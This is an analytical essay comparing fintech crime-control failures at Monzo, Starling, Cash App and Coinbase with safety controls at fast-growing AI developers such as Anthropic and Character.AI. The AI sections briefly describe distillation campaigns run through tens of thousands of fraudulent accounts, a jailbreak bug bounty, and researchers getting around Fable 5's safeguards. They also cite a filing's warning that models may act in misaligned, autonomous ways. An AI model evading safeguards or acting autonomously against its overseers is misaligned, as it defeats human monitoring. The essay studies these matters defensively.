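# What fintech control failures suggest about safety maturity at fast-growing AI companies

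## The cases and the meaning of safety maturity

Between September 2024 and July 2025, regulators in Britain and the United States fined three financial technology firms whose defences against crime had not kept up with their growth. Monzo and Starling are what the British authorities call challenger banks, which have no branches and which customers join and use through a phone app. Block, an American company, runs Cash App, a service for sending money between phones.

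Regulators gave nearly the same diagnosis in each case. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the systems that banks use to keep criminals out. According to its *Final Notice* (2025) on Monzo, key parts of the bank's defences "did not keep pace with the Firm's expansion", and its *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling has almost the same phrase. The diagnosis recurs in the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) *Consent Order* (2025) with Block. Adrienne Harris, who led the department at the time, stated it as a rule, quoted in PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App’s Anti-Money Laundering Failures*: "Compliance functions must keep pace with company growth or expansion."

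These cases suggest that young firms led by engineers tend to expand their product faster than the checks on it. If that is a general tendency, it may also hold for young AI companies, some of which have grown faster than any bank. But fines identify only failures, and a firm that grew just as quickly with sound defences would not have received a final notice. A 2021 FCA review of six challenger banks, which had more than eight million customers between them, provides somewhat better evidence of how common the problem was. It concluded that challenger banks as a whole needed to do more, and that most of the six did not ask customers about their income and occupation. The review covered only six banks in one country and had no slow-growing banks for comparison, so it cannot establish a rate. The cases do show in unusual detail how a safeguard falls behind a firm's growth.

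### What a bank must do against crime

A control, as auditors use the word, is a check or procedure inside a firm that prevents, detects or limits a harm. AI control, the research field that studies how to contain untrustworthy models, is a separate matter. Lag is the gap between the size and risk of a firm's business and what its controls can handle.

Most crime controls at British banks come from the Money Laundering Regulations of 2017. The controls start at onboarding, when the bank must identify a new customer, verify their identity, and learn what the account is for. If the customer is a business, the bank must also find out who ultimately owns it and verify the owners' identities.

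Next the bank rates each customer's risk. Higher-risk customers need closer checks, known in the regulations as enhanced due diligence. These customers include people with links to high-risk countries and "politically exposed persons", meaning people who hold prominent public office and those close to them.

Once an account is open, the bank uses transaction monitoring, a set of automated rules that flag unusual payments. Each flagged customer or payment is an alert, which has no effect until a person reviews it. The rules also depend on what the bank learned about the customer when the account was opened. A £9,000 transfer may be routine for a builder and odd for a student, and the software cannot tell the two apart without their occupations. Gaps in the checks at account opening therefore weaken later monitoring, a point the FCA made against Monzo.

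Sanctions screening is a narrower task. Governments freeze the assets of named people and organisations, and the British Treasury keeps a public list of them, which it aims to update within one working day of a new listing. Banks should check payments and both new and existing customers against the latest version. Finally, a bank that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

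American law follows the same outline. The Bank Secrecy Act and its implementing rules require a payment company to run a programme "reasonably designed" to prevent money laundering. New York imposes further duties on licensed money transmitters and virtual currency businesses, and Block is both.

The FCA expects a firm's controls to suit "the nature, scale and complexity" of its activities, so the duty rises as the firm grows, and a bank can break the rule if it grows without strengthening its controls.

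### Who checks whom

Banks commonly divide this work into three lines of defence. In the FCA's definitions for Starling, the first line is the people who run the business and operate its controls day to day. The second line is the compliance department and the risk functions, which are the staff whose job is to identify and limit harm the firm may cause or suffer. The third line is internal or external audit, which examines the other two.

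The arrangement exists because staff who earn the revenue have reasons to find a control too slow or too costly, while staff who do not share their targets have less at stake. Having three lines on an organisation chart is little evidence that they work. Starling had all three, and the consultants it hired in 2023 judged that all three had inadequately overseen a restriction the bank had accepted.

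### What a final notice is, and what a consent order is

Almost everything known about these failures comes from documents in which regulators set out their findings and penalties. These are final notices in Britain and a consent order in New York, not court judgments. Monzo and Starling each received a 30% discount on their fines for agreeing to resolve their cases early, which gives a firm a reason to settle even if it disagrees with minor details of the findings. NYDFS and Block settled "without further proceedings", and Block said it did not admit any of the findings (Claims Journal, 2025).

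No judge tested the evidence, and the regulator chose what to include, but much of the evidence came from the firms themselves. The Monzo notice draws on the bank's own compliance reports from 2018 and 2019, and Starling found and reported the fault in its sanctions screening. Dates, counts of accounts and quotations from internal reports therefore deserve a good deal of trust, more than adjectives such as "shockingly lax", which Therese Chambers, an FCA enforcement director, used to describe Starling's screening in the FCA's press release.

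The claim that growth outran controls is also partly an interpretation. The FCA gave further reasons for Monzo's weak checks at sign-up, including a wish to let customers join with little "friction" and an assumption that they would all use their accounts in much the same way. A small bank could have made both mistakes, but growth made them more serious.

Before fining the two British banks, the FCA had made each appoint a skilled person, an outside expert who reviews a firm at the regulator's demand. Each bank had also accepted a voluntary requirement, a restriction that a firm takes on at the regulator's request and is then legally bound by. The requirement barred each bank from opening accounts for high-risk customers, and both banks breached it.

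### The three cases in figures

| Firm | Customers | Size of the business | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monzo | 590,000 (February 2018) to 5.8m (February 2022) | Revenue £2.7m to £154m, same dates | £21.1m, FCA, July 2025 |
| Starling | About 43,000 (2017) to about 3.6m (2023) | Revenue £13,000 (2016) to £452.8m (2023) | £29.0m, FCA, September 2024 |
| Block (Cash App) | About 54m accounts active each month (June 2023) | Block's total assets $15.0bn (2021) to $34.1bn (2023) | $40m, NYDFS, April 2025 |

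Monzo's customer base grew almost tenfold in four years and had passed 12 million by April 2025. Starling's grew about 84-fold in six. Risk grew even faster than customer numbers, so a firm that expanded its controls only in step with its customer base could still fall behind. According to the FCA, Starling received 385 payments from abroad in 2017 and more than a million in 2023, a roughly 2,600-fold rise, and cross-border payments carry far more sanctions risk than domestic ones. Monzo added business accounts and lending, each of which brought kinds of abuse that a simple current account does not attract.

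The asset figures in the Block row cover the whole company, which also serves merchants, so they are a poor measure of how fast Cash App grew. A few months before the New York fine, 48 state regulators had together fined Block another $80m, as announced in *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App* from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS).

### Four questions about a control

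Safety maturity is the degree to which a firm's controls would pass four questions:

1. Is the control written down? Monzo had no definition of its own for a politically exposed person, so its staff had no consistent basis for deciding who was one.
2. Does it work on every case it should cover? A screening system that compares customers with only part of a sanctions list fails here, however well it handles that part.
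3. Has someone independent tested it? The tester may be a colleague in the second or third line, or an outsider, so long as it is not the person who built the control.
4. Is it enlarged as the business grows? In 2016 an outside consultant found Monzo's policies adequate "based on the size and complexity of the bank". That verdict was sound for a firm about to launch its first current account, and it expired as the firm grew.

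Auditors make a related distinction between a control's design and its operation. The design is adequate if the control would stop the harm when staff and systems carry it out as intended, and the operation is effective if they consistently do so. In late 2019 Monzo hired an outside firm to review both the design and the operation of its transaction monitoring.

A control can be sound in design but fail in operation, or the reverse. The skilled person who examined Monzo found that its monitoring rules ran as the bank intended, but the system was poorly designed because it did not record which payment had triggered an alert, so reviewers had to search for it. At Starling, a control meant to keep out customers the bank had already expelled for financial crime failed in operation when it stopped updating properly and let some of them back in.

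Documenting a control and scaling it with the business are mostly matters of design, while coverage is a matter of operation. Firms need independent testing to know how well they are doing on either. Without it, they tend to assess the design and assume the controls work in practice. Monzo's own 2020 risk assessment listed its controls with their "assumed effectiveness" and concluded that they would reduce money laundering if they operated effectively, so the conclusion depended mostly on that assumption.

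The four questions assess a firm's controls, which are only loosely related to the harm that follows. A firm with weak controls may avoid harm for years by luck, while one with strong controls may have designed them for the wrong danger. The risk of choosing the wrong danger is greater in AI, where nobody has a settled list of the dangers.

### Which AI companies resemble these firms

The comparison fits companies that had to build their controls while growing quickly around one main line of products. Four stand out: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; xAI, which Elon Musk founded and his rocket company SpaceX now owns; and Character.AI, whose users talk with invented personas. The first three are frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the most capable level. Character.AI is not, but it belongs here because of its large young audience and the harm a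 chatbot can do to its user.

The S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, records its growth in detail. The company listed in November and raised a record $81.3bn, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.29bn, up 14-fold from $1.16bn a year before, according to Rijo's report on the filing, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Monzo's revenue grew about 2.7-fold a year over the four years in the table.

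Growth has since slowed in relative terms. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8bn, up 45% in three months, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that pace, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

Revenue is a rough stand-in for the amount of activity that controls have to cover. It is a better one here than in many industries, because customers who pay by use supplied 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) put revenue per employee at $6.6m, second only to the chip maker Nvidia among ten large American technology and media firms. So Anthropic does a great deal of business with relatively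 few people. These figures don't show that its risk function is too small, because the 5,300 include researchers and salespeople, and software does much of the monitoring. They also can't be assumed to hold for the other three companies.

Google, Meta and Microsoft fit the comparison badly. They are large, long-established companies with compliance and audit departments that predate their AI products, and AI is only one of their businesses. Their AI teams may well move faster than their safeguards, but not because the companies are young and growing fast. Block makes this distinction a little less clear, because New York had licensed it as a money transmitter since 2013 and its controls still fell behind when one product grew quickly.

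Each bank control has a rough counterpart at an AI developer:

- Knowing the customer: checking who opens an account and, for a business, what it means to build with the model.
- Rating the risk: testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, as a safety framework prescribes (a developer's published statement of which abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them), and setting stricter terms for sensitive uses.
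- Monitoring transactions: scanning requests and answers for forbidden use, with people to review what the software flags.
- Screening against sanctions lists: blocking certain requests or answers outright.
- Reporting suspicion: telling the police or a government about a dangerous user or a serious incident.

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), a Safeguards Team monitors use and may warn, slow, suspend or cut off a customer, and uses with a higher risk of harm carry extra requirements. The policy also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers. This matters because nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where other companies presumably deal with the customer too.

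A published policy answers only the first of the four questions. On coverage, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to Nolan. Combined with Bloomberg's third-quarter number, that comes to roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn. Fried reported that some outside experts attribute much of it to distillation, the practice of querying a model an enormous number of times to train another one on the answers. Rule-breakers spent a lot of money before anyone stopped them, but Anthropic could publish an estimate only because it had looked for them.

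Two of Anthropic's warnings to investors also bear on the comparison, although companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The first, reported by Franzen, is that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems, a problem familiar to any bank with a growing backlog of alerts. The second, which Rijo found among the main risks in the filing, is that the company's models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". This risk has no parallel in banking, since Monzo had to guard against the people who opened accounts, while an AI developer must also guard against its own product.

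## Lighter checks at sign-up, with monitoring meant to catch the rest

Each question a bank asks new customers drives some of them away. People who must enter a salary, prove an address or explain what the account is for may give up halfway, and most of those who give up are honest. A young bank that wants to grow therefore has a commercial reason to ask little. It can also argue that asking little is safe because criminals lie on forms but their payments expose them, so staff do more good monitoring accounts than questioning applicants.

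Monitoring can make up for lighter checks at sign-up only if the bank knows enough about each customer to recognise an odd payment and someone competent reviews what the software flags. Customers must also be unable to do much damage before that review, and those the bank expels must stay out. Monzo knew too little about its customers and had trouble reviewing alerts. Cash App let expelled customers back in.

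### Why Monzo asked so little

Banks must learn what a new account is for. But the FCA found that, between October 2018 and August 2020, Monzo's procedures did not require staff to ask personal or business customers about the purpose of the account, how much money they would move, or how long and how regularly they would use it. The skilled person later reviewed 30 customer files, 18 personal and 12 business, and found no information in any of them about the account's purpose, expected activity or duration.

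This was partly because Monzo wanted sign-up to be frictionless and assumed that customers would all use their accounts in the same way. The bank already had evidence that this assumption was wrong, because its monitoring had picked up people using Monzo as a salary account, a second account or a travel account.

A better reason for the lighter checks came from an internal review early in the period. The reviewers concluded, with caveats, that Monzo knew enough about its customers. They found that customers' payments and links to suspicious customers were more useful signs of crime than sign-up checks alone. They conceded that Monzo collected less information than a traditional bank and relied on its monitoring rules to make up the difference. Some of their findings came from small samples, and they marked some as worth revisiting.

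That was a reasonable provisional view of a bank with a simple current account. Monzo then added lending and business accounts but kept asking the same few questions, even though its compliance staff called for more in 2018 and 2019. The gap was wider for businesses, because until August 2020 Monzo's procedures did not include the required identity checks on every owner. It later had to verify about 19,198 owners and controllers it had missed.

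### The address check

To join Monzo, a customer recorded a selfie video, which the bank compared with the photograph on an official identity document. A separate check compared the customer's name, date of birth and home address with the records of credit reference agencies. In early 2019 Monzo stopped requiring customers to pass the credit-agency check, because it had concluded that failure was not a reliable sign of criminal intent. About 20% of its existing current account customers had failed the check, as had 47% of those it then considered higher risk.

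These figures partly support Monzo, although they look damning. Suppose it regarded 2% of its customers as higher risk (the FCA did not publish the share). Of every 1,000 customers, 200 would fail the check, and only about nine of those would be higher-risk. A bank that refused everyone who failed would turn away about 190 ordinary people to stop those nine. Honest people can fail a credit-agency match because they have just moved or have never borrowed.

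The same figures show that the check helped identify higher-risk customers. If both percentages describe the same pool of customers, someone who failed was about three and a half times as likely to be in the higher-risk group as someone who passed, whatever the size of that group. Monzo could have let people who failed open an account and looked at them more closely, but it dropped the requirement instead.

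The FCA accepted that this did not breach the guidance on the money laundering rules at the time, but the practice undermined Monzo's own rule of serving only people living in the UK. The app accepted only UK postcodes, but Monzo did not check that customers lived at the addresses they gave. Applicants gave Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own business address. Others gave PO boxes, mail-forwarding addresses, the addresses of people Monzo had already expelled, or foreign addresses with a UK postcode attached. Some joined with a UK address and soon ordered a replacement card to an address abroad. When Monzo had to report its number of UK customers to the FCA in May 2020, it attached a note saying that it doubted the figure.

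For most of the period, Monzo also advertised online that it did not verify addresses, which was likely to attract people who would have failed the check. Posting a card to the stated address is itself a crude address check, but the "Same day Monzo" service let customers make payments before their card arrived. By mid-2020 Monzo was worried that not verifying addresses had affected the number of criminals it accepted, and it restored address verification that July.

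### The fraud database and the default rating

CIFAS is a British fraud prevention service whose members share records of people whose conduct looked fraudulent. In August 2018, Monzo tested what membership would add by checking a random sample of 69,685 existing customers against the CIFAS database. The match rate was 8.72%, or about 6,100 people, which CIFAS considered high. Monzo was not required to join. Its board approved membership in March 2020, and the checks at sign-up began in July 2020, nearly two years after the test.

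Monzo's own methods caught some of these people. It expelled 5,038 of the sampled customers as too risky, and a significant share of them matched the CIFAS records. But they had already opened accounts by then, and Monzo acknowledged that CIFAS membership would have kept the matching customers out and saved the operating costs and any fraud losses. In January 2021, while planning a clean-up of its customer base, Monzo described the CIFAS flag for misuse of an account as "the most predictive risk indicator".

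This result is consistent with the early internal review, which had rated behaviour above sign-up checks, because a CIFAS record is also evidence of behaviour, at another firm and before the customer applied. Monzo could have used it on the first day, whereas its own monitoring depended on what the customer did after joining. By January 2021 about 53,600 customers had failed the CIFAS screen, and Monzo expected to close the accounts of more than half of them.

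Monzo's procedures also made "No Identified Risk", one of four risk ratings for personal customers, the default at sign-up. Only political exposure and adverse press reports were expressly meant to affect the rating at that point. The press screening produced so many false matches that staff at times looked at the reports only if something else had raised a concern. Monzo also held each customer's tax residence, type of identity document and internet address, but did not use them to decide the rating.

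Most personal customers therefore had a rating that suggested Monzo had looked into them, when it had made hardly any inquiries. The FCA thought this gave a misleading picture of the risks Monzo faced. The skilled person found 4,213 active customers who had joined more than once, 36 of them more than four times. Two customers Monzo had expelled over financial crime had active accounts again, and both were rated as posing no risk.

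Monzo gave little extra scrutiny to the customers it did identify as higher risk. Its enhanced procedure for personal customers consisted mainly of the selfie check and a search for duplicate accounts, which were already part of the ordinary process. The skilled person read 14 higher-risk files and found no evidence of enhanced checks in any. Monzo also labelled some customers as politically exposed when they were not. When it reviewed 461 customers with that label, it removed the label from 145 who had never met the definition and closed its relationship with 66.

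### Why monitoring could not make up the difference

Monzo's monitoring rules were based on the size, number and type of payments. Whether a payment is unusual depends on what is usual for the customer, which Monzo had not asked about. In December 2017, before the period covered by the fine, the FCA asked how the bank could get meaningful results without knowing customers' expected activity. Very few of the rules used the customer's risk rating, so even an accurate rating would have made little difference to the monitoring.

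Monzo accepted crude ratings at sign-up because monitoring was meant to correct them, but the monitoring needed information that Monzo could only have collected at sign-up.

The outside firm that Monzo hired in late 2019 found that no document explained how to investigate an alert, and that staff without enough training or experience were doing key tasks. Reviewers used their own judgment to choose risk ratings. A significant number of alerts were false alarms, and Monzo had not adjusted the system to reduce them.

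Reviewers could close an alert as "Undecided" if they saw something odd but could not state a clear suspicion. In the first half of 2019 they marked 45% of alerts that way. They escalated some of these, but closing the rest could leave money laundering undetected. A larger team would have worked through the alerts faster but left many of these cases unsettled, because reviewers still would not have known the customer's job or reason for opening the account.

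The skilled person examined 30 cases that reviewers had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome in 14. In eight of those, the reviewers had not considered the case adequately and could have escalated it as a true alert. Of the 20 cases that the software had generated, seven contained no assessment of the payments that had triggered the alert, probably because the system didn't record which payments those were. The sample was small and excluded escalated alerts, so the error rate across all alerts may have been lower than 14 in 30.

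By August 2020, outside data quoted in an internal Monzo document indicated that the bank was receiving a larger share of reported fraudulent payments than its share of UK current accounts. In a later clean-up, Monzo reviewed 217,000 customers and closed the accounts of 44,163, just under 1% of all its customers. That is consistent with the bank's belief that nearly all its customers were harmless, but Monzo still had to find and remove tens of thousands of people whom better questions at sign-up might have kept out.

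### A limit on each account, and no limit on accounts

Cash App let customers open a restricted account without full identity verification. The account could send and receive only ordinary currency, up to $1,000 in any 30 days. This seems a sensible compromise, because it limits the harm an unverified customer can do. The $1,000 limit applied across accounts that used the same linked financial instrument, such as a bank card. NYDFS found that nothing limited the number of accounts, so a person with several instruments could open several accounts and exceed the limit.

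One suspicious activity report from Block covered 91 people who held 16,811 accounts, or about 185 each. Together they made 19,518 transactions worth $1.6m. Each account averaged little more than one transaction and roughly $95, less than a tenth of the monthly limit. Because the limit applied to each account and not to the person or group behind it, the group could move $1.6m without any account needing to come near the limit.

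Restricted accounts also let barred customers return. When Block filed a suspicious activity report on someone, it could put that person on a list of barred customers, but it did not stop them from opening a restricted account with the same email address, phone number, device or card. Until 2023, it did not screen restricted accounts against sanctions lists either. In a 2022 internal investigation, Block found that about 25 to 30 people in a Russian criminal network had opened 8,359 accounts with false information and automatically generated contact details. NYDFS acknowledged that Block immediately closed the accounts, filed reports and added new controls. But a backlog of unreviewed alerts had slowed its response to suspicious activity in general.

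AI developers also have to catch fraudulent accounts that get through sign-up. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training data for their own models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

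Each account made fewer than 700 exchanges on average, and a single request could look innocent. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, which shared payment methods, had synchronised timing and sent thousands of near-identical prompts. Monitoring across accounts can therefore work where a check on each account fails, and it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. Even so, Anthropic also tightened sign-up verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts had used most.

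### Character.AI and the age of its users

Monzo mainly lacked information about why its customers were opening accounts, whereas Character.AI lacked reliable information about its users' ages. The app asked new users for a date of birth, which a child can make up. Doe (2025), a parent who testified to the US Senate under that name, said Apple's store rated the app as suitable from age 12 when their autistic teenage son downloaded it in 2023. He later developed paranoia, panic attacks and thoughts of self-harm.

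In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with one of its chatbots. Her side alleged in Tech Justice Law Project's *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot’s Predatory, Deceptive Practices* that the chatbot had posed as a licensed therapist. More families sued. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which is on the plaintiffs' side, said one set of parents in Colorado had gone to great lengths to guard against harmful platforms. These are the families' claims, and they do not establish what caused any child's death.

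The company first responded by strengthening its checks on conversations. It promised parental controls, stronger content filters, notices about time spent and eventually a separate model for minors, according to Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*, but not age verification. A filter faces the same difficulty as a Monzo reviewer, because an intimate role-play that is unremarkable with an adult is alarming with a 13-year-old, and the text alone may not reveal the user's age.

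In October 2025 the company gave up on that approach for teenagers, announcing that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended chats from 25 November and would have a two-hour daily limit until then (Fortune, 2025). The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users. The company's statement cited concerns about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If the conversation itself may cause harm, better filters can't remove that harm, and the company has to know which users are minors.

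Character.AI then had to work out the ages of users it had already admitted. At first it relied on monitoring instead of a sign-up check, judging age partly by the type of character a user chose to chat with, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Monitoring may work better for a chatbot company than it did for Monzo, since a long conversation reveals more about a person than a list of payments does. But the company can't guess a user's age until they have started chatting. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes a planned system that combined an in-house model with outside verification tools such as Persona. Verification also has drawbacks, because it collects sensitive data and many teenagers have no official identity document.

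The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against the company in January, alleges that children could still reach open-ended chats after the restriction by entering a false birthdate. It also quotes a 2023 interview in which co-founder Noam Shazeer contrasted start-ups with large companies worried about products that can say anything. He planned to build the app and "launch as fast as we can".

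Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought a buyer under court supervision. It would close the platform if no suitable bid came, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The company told the court that high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators, had left it unable to generate enough cash, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The age checks alone therefore don't seem to explain the bankruptcy.

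### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic took the opposite course with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered dangerous and that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but decided against general release because of its large increase in capabilities, as it explained in the system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks. It gave access to 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, under a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*.

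The company said it first needed safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them on a less risky model, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests and answers for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When they detect one of these, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic planned a programme through which others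 could apply for access.

Anthropic set the classifiers to err towards blocking, accepting that they would sometimes stop harmless requests. In a bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

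In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that releasing abilities of this level to everyone would take safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". On 9 June it called its safeguards robust enough for general release. The earlier statement may have concerned safeguards both strong and precise enough to separate attackers from defenders, while Fable 5 blocks a good deal of legitimate work along with the attacks. The two announcements do not show how much changed in that week. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

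Fable 5 resembles Cash App's restricted account in that the company knows little about most users, so it limits what they can do and keeps full access for people it has vetted. A determined attacker could try to split a forbidden task into harmless-looking requests, much as the 91 people split their payments. Partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days. This monitoring backs up a block that already applies to every user, whereas Monzo relied on monitoring to replace checks it had not made.

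On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for all users. Monzo had similarly been unable to tell which of its customers lived in Britain, although it had set the residency rule itself, while the government imposed Anthropic's rule without warning.

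The company argued that the bypass enabled nothing that weaker models could not already do. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms, and it restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Its identity checks remain selective. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* describes how some users must show a government document in a few unspecified cases. The company also still separates public from vetted access. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

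All of these arrangements depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. If it publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer then has no accounts to check, no traffic to scan and no way to withdraw access. A developer that finds a danger in published weights cannot recall them, whereas Monzo could still close 44,163 accounts years late. Monitoring after publication therefore cannot make up for what the developer failed to test or remove beforehand.

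In June 2026, Anthropic warned that many other companies would probably have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this point because it sells access to closed models.

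## Review work that grows faster than the people who do it

Cash App's monitoring software ran throughout the app's years of fastest growth, but by 2020 more than 169,000 alerts were waiting for a person to read them. Such a backlog can build up even when reviewers work hard, because its length depends mostly on how fast alerts grow compared with staff.

### The arithmetic of a backlog

Each day, a backlog changes by the number of alerts that arrive minus the number reviewers clear. If reviewers take the oldest alert first, a new alert's wait in days is roughly the backlog divided by the number cleared per day. With 10,000 alerts ahead of it and 500 cleared a day, it waits about 20 days.

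Take an invented payments firm that receives 1,000 alerts a day and can clear exactly 1,000. Alerts then grow by 5% a month as customers join, while hiring raises capacity by 2% a month. With 30-day months, the queue develops like this:

| Month | Alerts a day | Cleared a day | Backlog at month's end | Wait for a new alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 1,020 | 900 | Under 1 day |
| 3 | 1,158 | 1,061 | 5,700 | 5 days |
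| 6 | 1,340 | 1,126 | 21,200 | 19 days |
| 12 | 1,796 | 1,268 | 91,000 | 72 days |
| 24 | 3,225 | 1,608 | 471,000 | 293 days |

In the first month the firm falls short by 30 alerts a day, which a manager could put down to a few people being on holiday. The team never shrinks, and after a year it clears 27% more alerts a day than at the start. The backlog comes from the three-point gap between the growth rates, and there would be none if alerts and capacity both grew by 5%, or both by 2%. Even a one-point gap, with capacity growing by 4%, leaves a backlog of about 32,600 alerts and a 20-day wait after a year.

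Clearing a backlog takes much more capacity than keeping it from growing. By month 12 the firm needs 42% more capacity to hold the backlog steady. To also clear it within 90 days, the firm would have to review about 2,800 alerts a day, 2.2 times its capacity, even if alert volume stopped growing. After that, it would need to review only about 1,800 a day, so temporary staff look attractive.

Real firms can soften this by reviewing the riskiest alerts first or retuning rules that mostly raise false alarms. But they also have to forecast the load so they can recruit and train reviewers before the alerts arrive.

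### Block's 169,000 alerts

Block failed to make that forecast. NYDFS found that the company had a backlog of about 18,000 alerts in 2018, which grew more than ninefold by 2020. It also found that the reports Block filed with the authorities between February 2021 and September 2022 came an average of 129 days after the alert, and some came more than a year after.

Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days from an alert to review it and recommend whether to report, but an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began. If the two averages cover the same alerts, more than half of the 129-day average was time in the queue, and faster investigators could have shortened only the rest. Meanwhile, suspicious activity could continue on the platform.

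These delays came after the growth of 2019 and 2020, which had contributed to the backlog, according to the regulator's statement in PYMNTS. A surge in customers may last a year, but the firm still has to work through all the reviews that piled up during it.

NYDFS attributed the backlog partly to Block's inability to predict how Cash App's growing customer base would affect alert volumes and staffing needs, and partly to new monitoring tools that improved the controls but raised more alerts. In the invented firm, a better tool that raised 20% more alerts from the first month would leave a backlog of 7,200 at the end of that month instead of 900. Better detection still has some value because a firm can review the worst cases first, but a firm that buys a new tool without adding reviewers mostly gets a longer backlog.

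### Coinbase's contractors

Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency trading platform, tried to clear a backlog quickly. Its January 2023 consent order with NYDFS describes the attempt month by month.

Coinbase's monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level, or about 16% growth a month. If alerts had grown at the same rate, the review team would have had to double its output roughly every five months. It fell far short. By the end of 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old, and more than 14,000 customers were waiting for enhanced due diligence. NYDFS blamed Coinbase's inability to predict or manage the volume and its shortage of compliance staff. An inadequate case management system made the problem worse.

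Coinbase told the regulator that it could clear the alerts by the end of February 2022. The company, which had just over 4,000 employees, hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" them. In April it reported that it had resolved the backlog.

Much of the work was bad. Coinbase's training in January and February was not suited to such a large workforce, and the company did not track attendance properly. The contractor firms did not always check quality to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing their checks. By March, a month before it reported success, Coinbase had found serious problems with some contractors in its own quality reviews. In May it hired an audit firm to examine three of these contractors, which had together cleared about 73,000 alerts.

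More than half of the alerts the auditors sampled failed. One contractor failed on 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of one kind, and Coinbase decided to re-review all of the roughly 11,000 alerts that contractor had cleared. It did the same with about 41,000 alerts from another contractor, whose failure rate on one kind of alert was 73%. NYDFS learned of the problem only in July.

The episode is good evidence that rushing can lower quality, but it doesn't show by how much. Coinbase had the three contractors audited because their work already looked poor, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the rest of the workforce, and NYDFS gave no error rate for Coinbase's regular staff. Careless review also happens without a rush. Monzo's reviewers, for example, closed many alerts as undecided. In the rush, Coinbase added reviewers faster than it could train them or check their work.

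Bad clearances also make the backlog look smaller than it is, because the queue falls by one whether the reviewer understood the case or merely closed it. If half of all clearances have to be redone, a team that clears 1,000 alerts a day is really clearing 500, and someone must also find the ones to redo. Coinbase's backlog of slower work gave a more accurate picture. In July 2022, three months after the company had declared its alert backlog resolved, more than 10,000 enhanced checks were still waiting.

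### Queues at an AI developer

Several kinds of work can pile up in the same way at AI developers. Requests that software or users flag as possible misuse are the closest equivalent to a bank's alerts. Someone must also read the logs of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software, to check whether they followed their instructions. Staff have to finish testing each model before its release, too.

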